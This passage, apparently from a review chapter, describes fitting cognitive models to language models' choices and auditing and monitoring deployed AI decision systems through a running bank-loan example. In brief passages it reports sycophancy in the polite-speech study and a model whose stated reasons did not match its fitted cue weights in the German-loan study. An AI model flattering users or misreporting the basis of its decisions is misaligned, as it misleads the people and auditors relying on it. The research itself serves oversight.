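new E = A · old E + the value of the latest outcome, if the player drew from that deck

For the other three decks, the second term is zero, so their expectations shrink by the factor A. A choice rule with a consistency parameter c then favours the decks with higher expectations.

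| Average estimate | A | α (outcome sensitivity) | λ (loss aversion) | c (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |

The paper calls A the learning rate and reports higher values for the AI systems than for people. In most learning models, a high learning rate means that new outcomes quickly replace old beliefs. Here A multiplies the old expectation, so a high value means that old outcomes fade slowly, and "retention" would be a better name. After ten rounds without choosing a deck, a player keeps 3% of the old expectation for that deck at the human value of A and 80% at DeepSeek-R1's.

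Even "retention" may reflect the set-up more than the systems. Every prompt contained a full record of earlier choices and payoffs, while people saw each result and then had to remember it. A fairer comparison would give people the same record or limit the systems' record to the last few rounds. If A fell sharply with the shorter record, that would mean it mostly reflects the prompt.

The meaning of each parameter also depends on the others. People and Gemini have the same average consistency (c), 0.41. But a deck that yields one unit of value every round builds up an expectation of 1/(1 − A), which is 3.4 for people and 76 for Gemini. Differences between decks can grow much larger for Gemini, so the same c makes its predicted choices far more decisive, and comparing c alone would be misleading.

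Li and colleagues checked their estimates by repeating the estimation, and they report that the runs agreed. This shows that the procedure gives consistent estimates, but showing that the model predicts the next draw would take a held-out test of the kind described earlier.

In another task from the same study, players bet a share of their points on whether a coin is in a red or a blue box. The fitted "risk aversion", ρ, ranges from 0.0018 for DeepSeek-R1 to 692 for Gemini, and the human median is 6.4. Gemini looks about 100 times as risk-averse as a typical person. In the model, the value of a losing bet is

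log(1 + ρ · points left after the loss)

When ρ is large, multiplying it by 100 adds almost the same amount to the value of every bet, so the comparison between bets barely changes. With 100 points at stake, this value drops by 2.92 from a 5% bet to a 95% bet at ρ = 6.4, and by 2.94 at ρ = 692. These two values of ρ predict practically the same bets, so Gemini's lower bets must come mostly from the other parameters. Only values well below 1 make a clear difference, so DeepSeek-R1's tiny ρ is more informative. It is consistent with the model's bets, which were around 90% of its points whatever the odds.

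### Estimates from noisy evidence

People who estimate lengths or durations tend to shift their answers towards the middle of the range they have seen. A Bayesian observer does this for a good reason. It combines an uncertain measurement x with a prior expectation, such as the average of earlier lengths, and weights each by its precision:

estimate = (1 − w) · x + w · prior mean

Suppose a marker sits at 0.8 on a line from 0 to 1, and the prior mean is 0.5. With a prior weight w of 0.2, the estimate is 0.74. If the picture is blurred and w rises to 0.4, the estimate falls to 0.68.

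Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine systems on four such tasks: estimating the position of a marker, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks were presented as text, images or both. Each prompt included the earlier trials and the system's own answers, from which the system could form a prior. They fitted a straight line, the observer described above, and a third model that updates its expectation after every trial.

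A good fit to the observer above can't show that a system reasons about uncertainty. The observer's formula is a straight line in x with a slope of 1 − w, so any habit of giving answers near the middle would fit it as well. Ma and colleagues therefore looked at how the fitted prior weight changed when they changed the task. A Bayesian observer should rely more on its prior when the image is blurred or when it has seen more earlier trials. They made five such changes in each of the three tasks with images. Each change scored 1 if the prior weight rose or stayed the same, −1 if it fell, and 0 if the system had nearly stopped using the current measurement. The total can range from −15 to 15. If the weights moved up or down at random, it would lie between −3 and 3 about 70% of the time.

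This is a much better test than the fit alone, because a fixed habit wouldn't respond to blur. It isn't conclusive, since two of the five changes were hints in the prompt about the range of values or the noise, and a system that only followed the hints would also score points.

More accurate systems generally showed stronger signs of Bayesian behaviour, though Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was an exception. But accurate systems don't always use evidence well. When text and image are both available, the best combination weights each source by the inverse of its variance. If answers from images have four times the variance of answers from text, the text should get 80% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but used the images inefficiently, which an audit using only clear text would have missed.

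Very accurate answers also raise the problem seen with the reasoning systems' gambles. If a system always gives the right answer, w is zero and the prior mean drops out of the formula. Such answers can't show what the system would expect if the evidence were poor, however many are collected, so researchers have to degrade the evidence first.

### Honesty against kindness

A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. In 2020 Yoon and colleagues proposed a model of what people say in this situation, and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted it to language models. The speaker picks one of eight remarks, such as "terrible" or "not amazing", and is more likely to pick those with a higher total utility:

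U = ω_inf · informational + ω_soc · social + ω_pre · presentational

Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true number of stars. Social utility is the number of stars that the listener will infer on average, since people like to hear that their cake was good. Presentational utility is high when the listener is likely to infer the mixture of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. That mixture is a further parameter, φ, which runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty).

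An example with invented numbers and no presentational part shows how the weights affect the speaker's choice. After "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 80% and two stars 20%, an average of 1.2. After "not amazing", one to four stars are equally likely, an average of 2.5. With weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness, "terrible" scores 0.7 · ln(0.8) + 0.3 · 1.2 = 0.20 and "not amazing" scores −0.22. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 0.63 and 0.95, so the speaker hedges by saying "not amazing".

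To fit the model, Murthy and colleagues first asked each system whether each remark was true of a one-star cake, a two-star cake and so on, 52 times per combination. The answers gave them the literal meanings that the imagined listener starts from. They then recorded which remark the system chose for every star rating in 13 situations, including cakes, poems and presentations. Finally, they used Bayesian inference to estimate the weights, φ and a consistency parameter from those choices.

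Instructions changed the weights substantially. When the prompt told systems to be accurate rather than make someone feel good, the informational weight was high and φ rose sharply. In people given the same goals, these two parameters shift in a similar direction, but much less. Systems that reason before answering also had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that don't. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers compared different systems, such as ChatGPT-4o without reasoning and o4-mini with it.

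They also followed two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through training on human or synthetic preferences. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training. A dataset that rewards following instructions and truthfulness led to a higher informational weight, and one that emphasises harmlessness led to a higher social weight. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or training method. Qwen kept a higher informational weight than Llama throughout.

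For the commercial systems, Murthy and colleagues tested the fitted parameters on answers left out of the fitting. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameters, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Random parameters are easy to beat because they could be anything from total bluntness to total flattery, and from near-random choice to great consistency. Beating them shows that the fitted values contain some information about the system. It doesn't show that the model needs three utilities, or that it predicts well. Suppose the error is an average over the eight remarks and a system always makes the same remark. A forecast that gave this remark a probability of 54% and divided the rest evenly would have an error of 0.03, or 0.06 if the probability were 35%.

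The baseline had random weights but used the same literal meanings and equations as the fitted model, so it already favoured remarks that suit the cake. Still, more useful comparisons would be a speaker who picks any literally true remark, a version of the model without the presentational term, and a version with one set of weights for all systems. A table of how often a system makes each remark at each star rating would show how much predictable behaviour the model misses. If the table predicted remarks much better than the model did, the weights would be a poor summary of the system's tact.

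### What a parameter's name claims

The names given to these parameters don't affect forecasts, but they do affect what people conclude about tasks that nobody has tested. If a system is called "loss-averse", people would expect it to turn down a fair bet, hold on to a bad investment and be slow to approve a risky loan.

DeepSeek-R1's estimated loss aversion (λ) varied widely between tasks. It was 1.87 in the deck task of Li and colleagues. Ge and colleagues estimated it at 1,000 for gambles with stated odds and 1.20 when the same gambles were presented as lists of payoffs. An auditor could draw no conclusion about loans from these three numbers. Gemini-2.5-Flash's estimates were closer in two tasks, at 1.50 in the lotteries of Wang and colleagues and 1.58 for the gambles with stated odds. It chose less consistently than the reasoning systems, so its choices contained more information about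 λ. But its estimate on lists of payoffs was 0.91, which would mean that it weighs losses slightly less than gains.

The polite-speech model has a different problem, which is that the name "social weight" can mislead. When Murthy and colleagues told systems to make the listener feel good, the social weight stayed low, while the presentational weight rose and φ fell towards kindness. The researchers had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, where a system puts more weight on appearing kind than on the listener's happiness. That is a reasonable reading of the model, but the systems had only followed an instruction to be nice. Someone who took the social weight as a measure of kindness would conclude that asking a system to be kind doesn't make it care about kindness. Describing the weight literally, as "the weight on how many stars the listener will infer", would make that mistake less likely.

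Naming a fitted parameter after a human trait, such as loss aversion, requires more evidence than a good fit. The choices offered must make it possible to estimate the parameter. For loss aversion, this means offering gains and losses together, close to the point where the system switches from one option to the other. The estimate should then stay roughly the same when only the wording or the order changes. It should also predict choices in another task where the trait implies specific behaviour.

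The bank's auditor could run that test on her system. She would estimate λ from mixed lotteries, repeat the lotteries with the probabilities in words, and offer the system pairs of loans that differ in possible profit and possible loss. If a λ of about 2 predicted the choices in all three settings, "loss-averse" would be a fair description of how the system decides. If it predicted only the choices in the numerical lotteries, she should limit the reported result to those.

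## Letting a program search for the decision rule

People wrote all the candidate rules discussed so far. Take-the-best, tallying and prospect theory are ideas about human decisions, and a language model may follow a rule that nobody has thought of. A second language model can write the candidates instead, each as a short program that takes the information the first model was given and returns a probability for each option.

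### The search loop

1. The researcher describes the task, fixes the program's inputs and outputs, and supplies a starting program. This can be a known rule or one that gives every option the same probability.
2. A language model (the proposer) reads some earlier programs with their scores and writes a changed version. For the bank's system, it might add a line that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever else the form contains.
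3. An optimiser fits the program's parameters to the recorded decisions.
4. The program gets a score for predicting decisions left out of the fitting, and usually another for simplicity, because long programs overfit easily.
5. The best programs go back to the proposer.

Good scoring matters a great deal because it filters out bad proposals, so most of the proposals can be bad without much harm.

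### First uses on people

Psychologists developed the method to predict people's decisions. Rmus and colleagues built an early version called GeCCo, in which the proposer gets a description of an experiment and some participants' choices. The proposer writes three programs in each of ten rounds. After each round it gets the best program so far and a list of the parameter names it has already used. In four experiments, on choice, learning, planning and memory, the final programs fitted new participants' choices at least as well as the best published models.

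But invalid programs can also score well. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks. On each task, only three of the five final programs were valid. Some of the others used the choice they were supposed to predict, and some gave probabilities that didn't add up to one. Kwon and colleagues' own system tests every program before scoring it. For example, it scrambles the data from later rounds and rejects any program whose prediction for the current round changes. All 15 of its final programs were valid. An auditor needs similar checks if her file of past applications also records what happened after each decision.

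Centaur's developers used a less automatic method to find a rule. Centaur is a large model trained on human behaviour. They gave another language model data on people's choices between products with four expert ratings, and it produced the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum, but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on a criterion similar to BIC). The developers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, which a more reliable expert had favoured. Replacing the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics lowered the score to 71.7. Comparing a rule's misses with an opaque forecaster's predictions is worth copying,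 because it can show which misses are predictable and which are probably noise.

Jagadish and colleagues' automated system found that people give a one-point lead in a rating more weight near the bottom of the scale than near the top. In a preregistered follow-up, new participants chose between a product that led 1 to 0 on one rating and a product that led 5 to 4 on another. They picked the first 58% of the time.

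*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) ran the same loop on choices simulated by Centaur. The better of its two final theories predicted real people's choices with a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.018 for theories found using people's choices. But a search like this could also produce a theory that describes the simulator rather than people. An auditor who searched on a cheaper model related to the bank's system would run the same risk.

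All these programs predict people, not AI systems. The loop carries over, though, since it needs only a record of inputs and choices.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), applied the method to both humans and LLMs. They played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A player who picks moves at random, which is the Nash equilibrium strategy, can't be exploited. To win more than a third of the rounds, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

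The opponents were 15 simple bots. Seven followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Four language models each played every bot 20 times, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, probably because the models found the bots' patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate against the bots with fixed patterns. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as its games went on.

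The researchers then ran a separate search for each of the five kinds of player, using AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose new programs. The starting program was the Nash player. Each new program could have up to ten parameters and carry a record from one round to the next.

One of the two scores was the cross-validated likelihood, which is roughly the average probability that a program gave to the moves the player actually made. The other was Halstead effort, a measure of how hard code is to understand:

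effort = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂) · (η₁ / 2) · (N₂ / η₂)

Here η₁ is the number of distinct operators, such as + and ×, and η₂ is the number of distinct operands, such as variables. N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, counting repeats. The line "score = a × income + b × savings" has three distinct operators that occur four times in total, and five operands that occur once each. Its effort is 9 · 3 · 1.5 · 1 = 40.5. Adding a third cue with its own weight raises the effort to 64.8.

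The Nash player's likelihood is 1/3 by definition. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.491, about the same score a forecaster would get by giving one move a probability of 76% in every round, splitting the rest evenly between the other moves, and being right 76% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also compared the best programs with two stronger models. The first, from behavioural game theory, learns the value of each move separately for each possible sequence of the last two rounds. The programs predicted all five kinds of player better than this model did. The second was a recurrent neural network, a flexible model that processes the game round by round but gives no readable rule. The programs did about as well as the network on people and GPT OSS 120B, and better on the other three, probably because the network overfitted.

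These scores measure how well each method predicts more games against the same bots. The researchers searched for programs on half of the games and tested them on the other half, refitting the parameters to part of the test games. They reported the best of three attempts for every method, which slightly inflates all the scores. The only change in conditions they tested was a mild one, multiplying the payoffs by ten, which lowered the likelihood for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.491 to 0.462.

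### What the programs contain

For each player, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best.

The program for people keeps a table of how well each move has done, given the player's previous move and the opponent's recent ones. It also keeps a running tally of how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. After each round, the program updates the value of the player's move, at different speeds for results that were better or worse than expected. It also has a bias towards repeating an earlier move.

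The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same two parts but uses more information from each round. It also updates the values of the two moves that the system did not make, using what they would have earned. Instead of a tally, it keeps a 3 × 3 table of how often each of the opponent's moves follows each possible previous move. It uses this table to forecast the opponent's next move, calculates what each reply would earn on average, and adds that amount to the reply's learned value. The program also has a few biases, including one towards repeating the last move.

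The difference matters against a bot that usually plays the move that beats its own last one. Rock leads to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, so over a long game the bot plays each move a third of the time and looks random in a tally. The 3 × 3 table shows that the bot follows each move with the one that beats it about 90% of the time. The program for people can still learn to beat the bot through its table of payoffs, but it learns about only one move per round.

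Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger systems win more because they keep more complex models of the opponent. That fits their faster learning, but the comparison with people is uneven because the systems had the full history in every prompt, as in the deck task. The researchers also fitted one set of parameters to all 411 people, so the human program describes an average player and may miss individuals who tracked sequences.

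### Many programs fit equally well

For every kind of player, the search produced many programs that were about equally accurate but differed in complexity. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 also predicted the other two models' moves well. The gap from the best-fitting program was 0 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT-5.1's. The program for GPT-5.1 tracks the opponent's last two moves, while the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks only the last one, so accuracy gives little reason to say whether Gemini 2.5 Pro itself tracks one move or two.

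*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The paper's proposer receives a wrong answer and a program for the correct rule, then edits up to eight lines of the program to reproduce that answer. In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red, and a program that colours the rightmost shape red reproduces people's most frequent mistake. Excluding near misses and copied grids, the method reproduced between 51% and 63% of the wrong answers from GPT OSS 120B and Qwen3.5-27B.

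To test the search, LeGris and colleagues planted 148 errors by changing correct programs. The search found programs that reproduced all but one of the wrong answers, but it recovered the original program only about two thirds of the time. Finding these programs is also easier than forecasting, because the proposer has already seen the answer. An auditor would have to run them on new puzzles to find out whether they predict anything.

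One response is to rely on the features that the good programs share. In the rock-paper-scissors study, nearly all the programs with the best trade-offs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the values of moves, and most of those that fitted well modelled the opponent. Another response is to keep several programs and average their forecasts, much as *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) keeps a distribution over candidate programs instead of choosing one.

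If the auditor can collect more data, the best response is to test the programs on cases where their predictions differ. Kwon and colleagues give an example from a task in which the best of three options changes every 15 rounds. In the standard model, people differ in how strongly they react to good and bad results, while in the program they found, people differ in how quickly they forget options they haven't chosen. Only the program with forgetting predicts that the longer people have left an option alone, the slower they will be to return to it.

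### The proposer knows the textbooks

A language model that writes candidate rules has been trained on the psychology literature, so its candidates may be familiar ideas in new combinations. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) notes that such searches inherit biases from the language model's training data. In the rock-paper-scissors study, the instructions may have added to this bias by describing the language model as an expert in behavioural game theory and asking it for models of human behaviour. The ideas that good programs share are therefore weaker evidence about the players, because those ideas could come from the language model as well as from the players.

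Researchers have tested this by simulating decision-makers with strange rules. Jagadish and colleagues' system needed five cycles to recover rules such as alternating between options or following the least valid cue. It needed up to 20 cycles to get close to two others, including one that goes against the majority of cues. A similar system in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) generally recovered "alien" rules, such as judging lopsided sequences to be more random, better than ordinary ones. However, it was run only once on each alien rule.

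The starting program also affects the result, and starting from a textbook model can make it worse. On learning and memory tasks, Kwon and colleagues' searches found better programs when they started from almost nothing than from the standard model (for learning, a BIC of 70.6 against 74.5, where lower is better). On a planning task, starting from the standard model worked much better, with a BIC of 221 against 241. Running the search from both takes little extra effort.

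These results show that data can lead a search away from familiar theories. But people invented all the strange rules, and each can be stated in one sentence. A language model's actual rule might depend on dozens of small features of wording, and no recovery test has shown that a search would find such a rule.

### Short code can be hard to read

Halstead effort depends on symbol counts, regardless of what the symbols mean, so renaming "income" to "x7" in the earlier example leaves it at 40.5. "Simplest" is also relative, since the program chosen for GPT-5.1 is about 130 lines long.

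Names and comments can also mislead. The program for GPT OSS 120B includes a bonus that, according to its comment, is for switching moves. If the system has just played rock and then paper, the code adds the same amount to rock and paper and nothing to scissors. Repeating paper therefore gets the same bonus as going back to rock, which isn't a preference for switching. Wang and colleagues still list this program as having a bias towards changing moves.

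Anyone can check a program by entering "rock, then paper" and seeing which probabilities change, or by deleting a line and measuring how much accuracy the program loses. Kwon and colleagues automate part of this checking by having the proposer remove parameters that duplicate one another or hardly vary between people, as long as the fit stays about the same.

How much accuracy to give up for readability depends on what the program is for. Suppose a search on the bank's system finds a five-line program that predicts 85% of its decisions and a 60-line program that predicts 87%. The auditor could use the long one to forecast decisions and the short one to explain the system to the bank, as long as she also shows the bank the applications on which the two disagree.

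## Auditing and monitoring a system with a fitted rule

Once the auditor has a rule that predicts the bank's system, she can use it to audit and monitor the system. In an audit, she compares the system's cue weights with weights that the bank would accept or the law would allow. For monitoring, she keeps comparing the rule's predictions with new decisions to notice when something changes.

### Measuring how similar two policies are

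Weller and Barkett compare a language model's weights with an organisation's by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (β_org · β_LLM) / (‖β_org‖ × ‖β_LLM‖)

Here β_org and β_LLM are the two lists of cue weights. The numerator multiplies the two weights on each cue and adds up the products. Each ‖β‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

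Suppose the bank's policy gives income and repayment record a weight of 2 each, savings a weight of 1 and sex a weight of 0. The system uses the same weights except that it gives sex a weight of 1. The products of the matching weights add up to 9, and the two weight vectors have lengths of 3 and 3.16, so the cosine is 0.95. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though the system gives sex as much weight as savings. An auditor should therefore check any forbidden cue separately, however high the cosine is.

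The cosine does not depend on the overall size of the weights. This is useful because a more consistent system gets larger logistic weights even if its priorities are the same. The cosine also leaves out the regression's constant, so two systems with a cosine of 1 can approve very different shares of applicants.

Correlated cues are a bigger problem. If the cues are standardised and uncorrelated, the cosine equals the correlation between the two weighted sums, which is G in the lens model equation. But if income and savings nearly always rise together, a lender who looks only at income and a lender who looks only at savings make nearly the same decisions, even though the cosine between their weights is 0.

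### Fair-trial cases

Weller and Barkett applied the cosine to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes/no cues about matters such as delay, access to counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models then decided the cases, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's decisions and another to the court's.

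The models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 also scored above 0.82, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini may have had an advantage because it had coded the cues itself, but Grok did about as well without that advantage.

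Models whose weights were more like the court's also agreed with more of its verdicts (r = 0.85). This correlation pools three versions of the experiment for each of the ten models. Its 30 points are therefore not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The court's own weights are also rough estimates. The regression on the court's decisions had an AUC of only 0.714, meaning it gave a case with a violation a higher probability than a case without one about 71% of the time.

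In the second version of the experiment, the prompt described the court's weights, calling each cue a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the gain was statistically significant for three that had started lower. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.91, from −0.21 to about 0.70. In the third version, the prompt told each model how its own weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity by 0.76 but lowered Grok's by 0.35. An organisation that finds that a model uses the wrong weights can therefore try stating its policy in the prompt, but it has to fit the rule again to see whether that worked.

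### German loans and protected attributes

On the German loan applications, by contrast, the five models' decisions were highly predictable (AUCs above 0.9) but no more accurate than coin flips. A regression fitted to the historical labels reached 71.5% accuracy, so the cues contained useful information. The models' similarity to the historical weights was between −0.25 and 0.06. Models with higher similarity tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.77), but this depended mostly on GPT-5.4-nano, and the correlation fell to 0.36 without it.

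A high similarity between a model's weights and those in the historical data might be undesirable. Weller and Barkett measured each cue's relative weight, which is its share of the total. In the historical data, this was 0.16 for personal status and sex and 0.13 for foreign-worker status, about as much as for housing (0.16) or length of employment (0.17). A system that copied these weights perfectly would treat sex and nationality as ordinary risk factors, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. On average, the models gave both attributes less weight than they had in the historical data.

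The researchers then put the historical weights in the prompt, as they had done with the court's weights. The table shows the average relative weights of the five models.

| Cue | Without the historical weights in the prompt | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Loan duration | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Credit amount | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Foreign-worker status | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Personal status and sex | 0.08 | 0.07 |

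The models gave more weight to the financial cues but not to the protected ones. Training against discrimination could explain this, but so could a general inability to adopt an arbitrary policy, and Weller and Barkett can't tell which. The weight on foreign-worker status probably fell partly because the weights are relative, so a larger weight on the checking account leaves less for the other cues. Either way, the stated reasons would have misled an auditor, because Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases.

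The dataset complicates the comparison. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, the labels record whether borrowers repaid their loans, not what the bank decided, although Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's policy. In the lens model, the historical weights therefore belong to the truth side and not to a second judge. The survey also reports that the 1994 release has the foreign-worker code reversed and that an applicant's sex can't be recovered from it. Weller and Barkett cite that release, and if they used its codes unchanged, the weights on foreign-worker status and sex don't mean what their names suggest.

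Weller and Barkett conclude that an organisation can aim for similarity to its policy if that policy is legitimate and clear. They add that if the policy is contested, the fitted weights still show what the system relies on, but nobody should try to maximise the similarity. For the bank's auditor, the better comparison is probably the policy the bank would defend today, with zero weight on every attribute the law excludes.

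Women can score lower than men even if the fitted rule gives sex a weight of zero. Suppose the rule deducts ten points for part-time work, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men who apply work part time. This alone makes women's average score three points lower than men's. The auditor can show the bank where the gap comes from, but whether part-time work is an acceptable cue is a legal question.

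### Language models as judges of other models' answers

In the loan audit, the cues come from a form. When the cases are free text, two systems may decide differently because they read the text differently or because they have different priorities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes in language models that judge which of two answers to a question is better, a task developers now often give to AI.

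The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the better answer overall and, in separate prompts, the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. The researchers showed the judges every pair in both orders and kept an attribute judgment only if it was the same both times. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts a judge's overall choices from its own attribute judgments. They excluded two of the 21 judges from this analysis because the order of the answers biased them too strongly.

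The fitted rules predicted about 82% of the choices left out of the fitting. To check that the weights were more than noise, Cao and colleagues fitted them separately on two halves of the data. The estimated reliability was between 0.91 and 0.99 for every judge. The judges do seem to weight the attributes differently. Weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61, compared with 0.94 in simulations where all 19 judges had the same true weights, so estimation error accounts for little of the difference. The correlation was still only 0.58 when the researchers replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority's.

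The judges' readings of the text were more alike. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. But this figure depends on the filter. In a check that used only one presentation order, judges agreed on attributes about as often as on winners (76.5% against 76.7%), so the high agreement holds only for differences that both judges detect reliably.

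Individual weights are easy to misread. With the shared attribute judgments, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, but the average judge found a consistent difference in empathy in only 15% of pairs, compared with 37% for the correctness of the final answer. Empathy also overlaps with warmth and friendliness, which have their own weights. An auditor who wants to know how often empathy beats correctness should look at the pairs in which one answer is more empathetic and the other is more correct.

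Changing the weights directly worked well. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, most of them human preferences. Average agreement with labels left out of the fitting rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Giving a judge a written list of criteria was less reliable. For Qwen3.5-4B, the list improved accuracy but moved the fitted weights further from the target. The bank could similarly have the system rate each part of an application, then combine the ratings itself using weights it has approved.

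### Watching agreement after deployment

To monitor the system, the auditor keeps the rule fixed and counts how many new decisions it matches. If the rule matched 88% of the decisions left out of the fitting, it should match about 352 of the next 400. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.88 × 0.12) = 6.5. A count of 345 is unremarkable, but 332 is about three standard deviations below the expected count and is a warning that something may have changed. If nothing had changed, a count that low would occur in about one batch in 500.

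This calculation treats the 88% as exact. If the auditor estimated it from only 400 decisions, the estimate has as much sampling error as the new count, and the standard deviation of the difference is 9.2. A count of 332 is then only 2.2 standard deviations low. If the estimate comes from 4,000 decisions, the standard deviation is 6.8, so a large test set makes a drop in the count easier to detect.

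Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If she checks a batch every week and sets the alarm at 339, two standard deviations down, she will get at least one false alarm in about four years out of five. Lowering the threshold to 332 reduces that to about one year in ten. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) handles this by adding up the evidence from successive checks with a statistic designed for repeated testing.

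She should also count agreement on approvals and rejections separately. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved only 5.5% of the German applicants, so a rule that rejects everyone would match 94.5% of its decisions. If the system began approving a different 5.5%, that rule's agreement would stay at 94.5%.

### What a warning can mean

The simplest explanation for a warning is that the cases have changed. Suppose the rule matches 95% of decisions on clear applications and 67% on borderline ones. If a quarter of applications are borderline, the overall agreement is 88%. If the borderline share rises to 43%, perhaps because the economy has worsened, the expected number of matches in a batch of 400 falls to 332, even though the system decides as before. The auditor can check for this using the rule's own probabilities. If the rule gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, it predicts approval, and the probability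 of a match is 60%. Adding up the match probabilities for the whole batch gives the count she should have expected.

The second explanation is that the system has changed. To test this, the auditor resubmits a fixed set of old applications. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, measures the share of requests on which two successive versions choose different outcomes, and recommends using both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set from changed conditions. A different outcome may be an improvement, so someone should inspect the cases that differ before judging the change. The auditor also needs a baseline, because a system with random variation can give different outcomes for the same application. If two runs of the same version differ on 30 of 1,000 applications, then 35 differences after an update are no cause for concern, but 60 are.

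Providers don't always announce changes to their models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which providers offer their models) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be stable. The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint and in experiments could detect a single step of further training. It works only where the provider reports token probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach did so.

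A sensitive alarm can go off for reasons that don't matter to the bank. Chauvin and colleagues' method can't distinguish a new version of the model from new hardware or software underneath it. Leshin and colleagues instead compare short answers to a fixed set of prompts, which requires no token probabilities. When they flagged a change at one provider, the company confirmed it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, nearly every check of the same model triggered an alarm. So it makes sense to run the cheap test often and resend the old loan applications whenever it signals a change, because only that shows whether any decisions are different.

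If the system decides the old applications as before and the new batch is no harder than usual, the rule is probably missing a cue. Perhaps the bank has started to take applications from people who earn their income through delivery apps. The rule has no weight for app income because it never appeared in the old applications, but it may strongly affect the system's decisions. With 332 matches there are 68 mismatches, about 20 more than usual. If 25 of them involve app income, the auditor can code that as the next cue.

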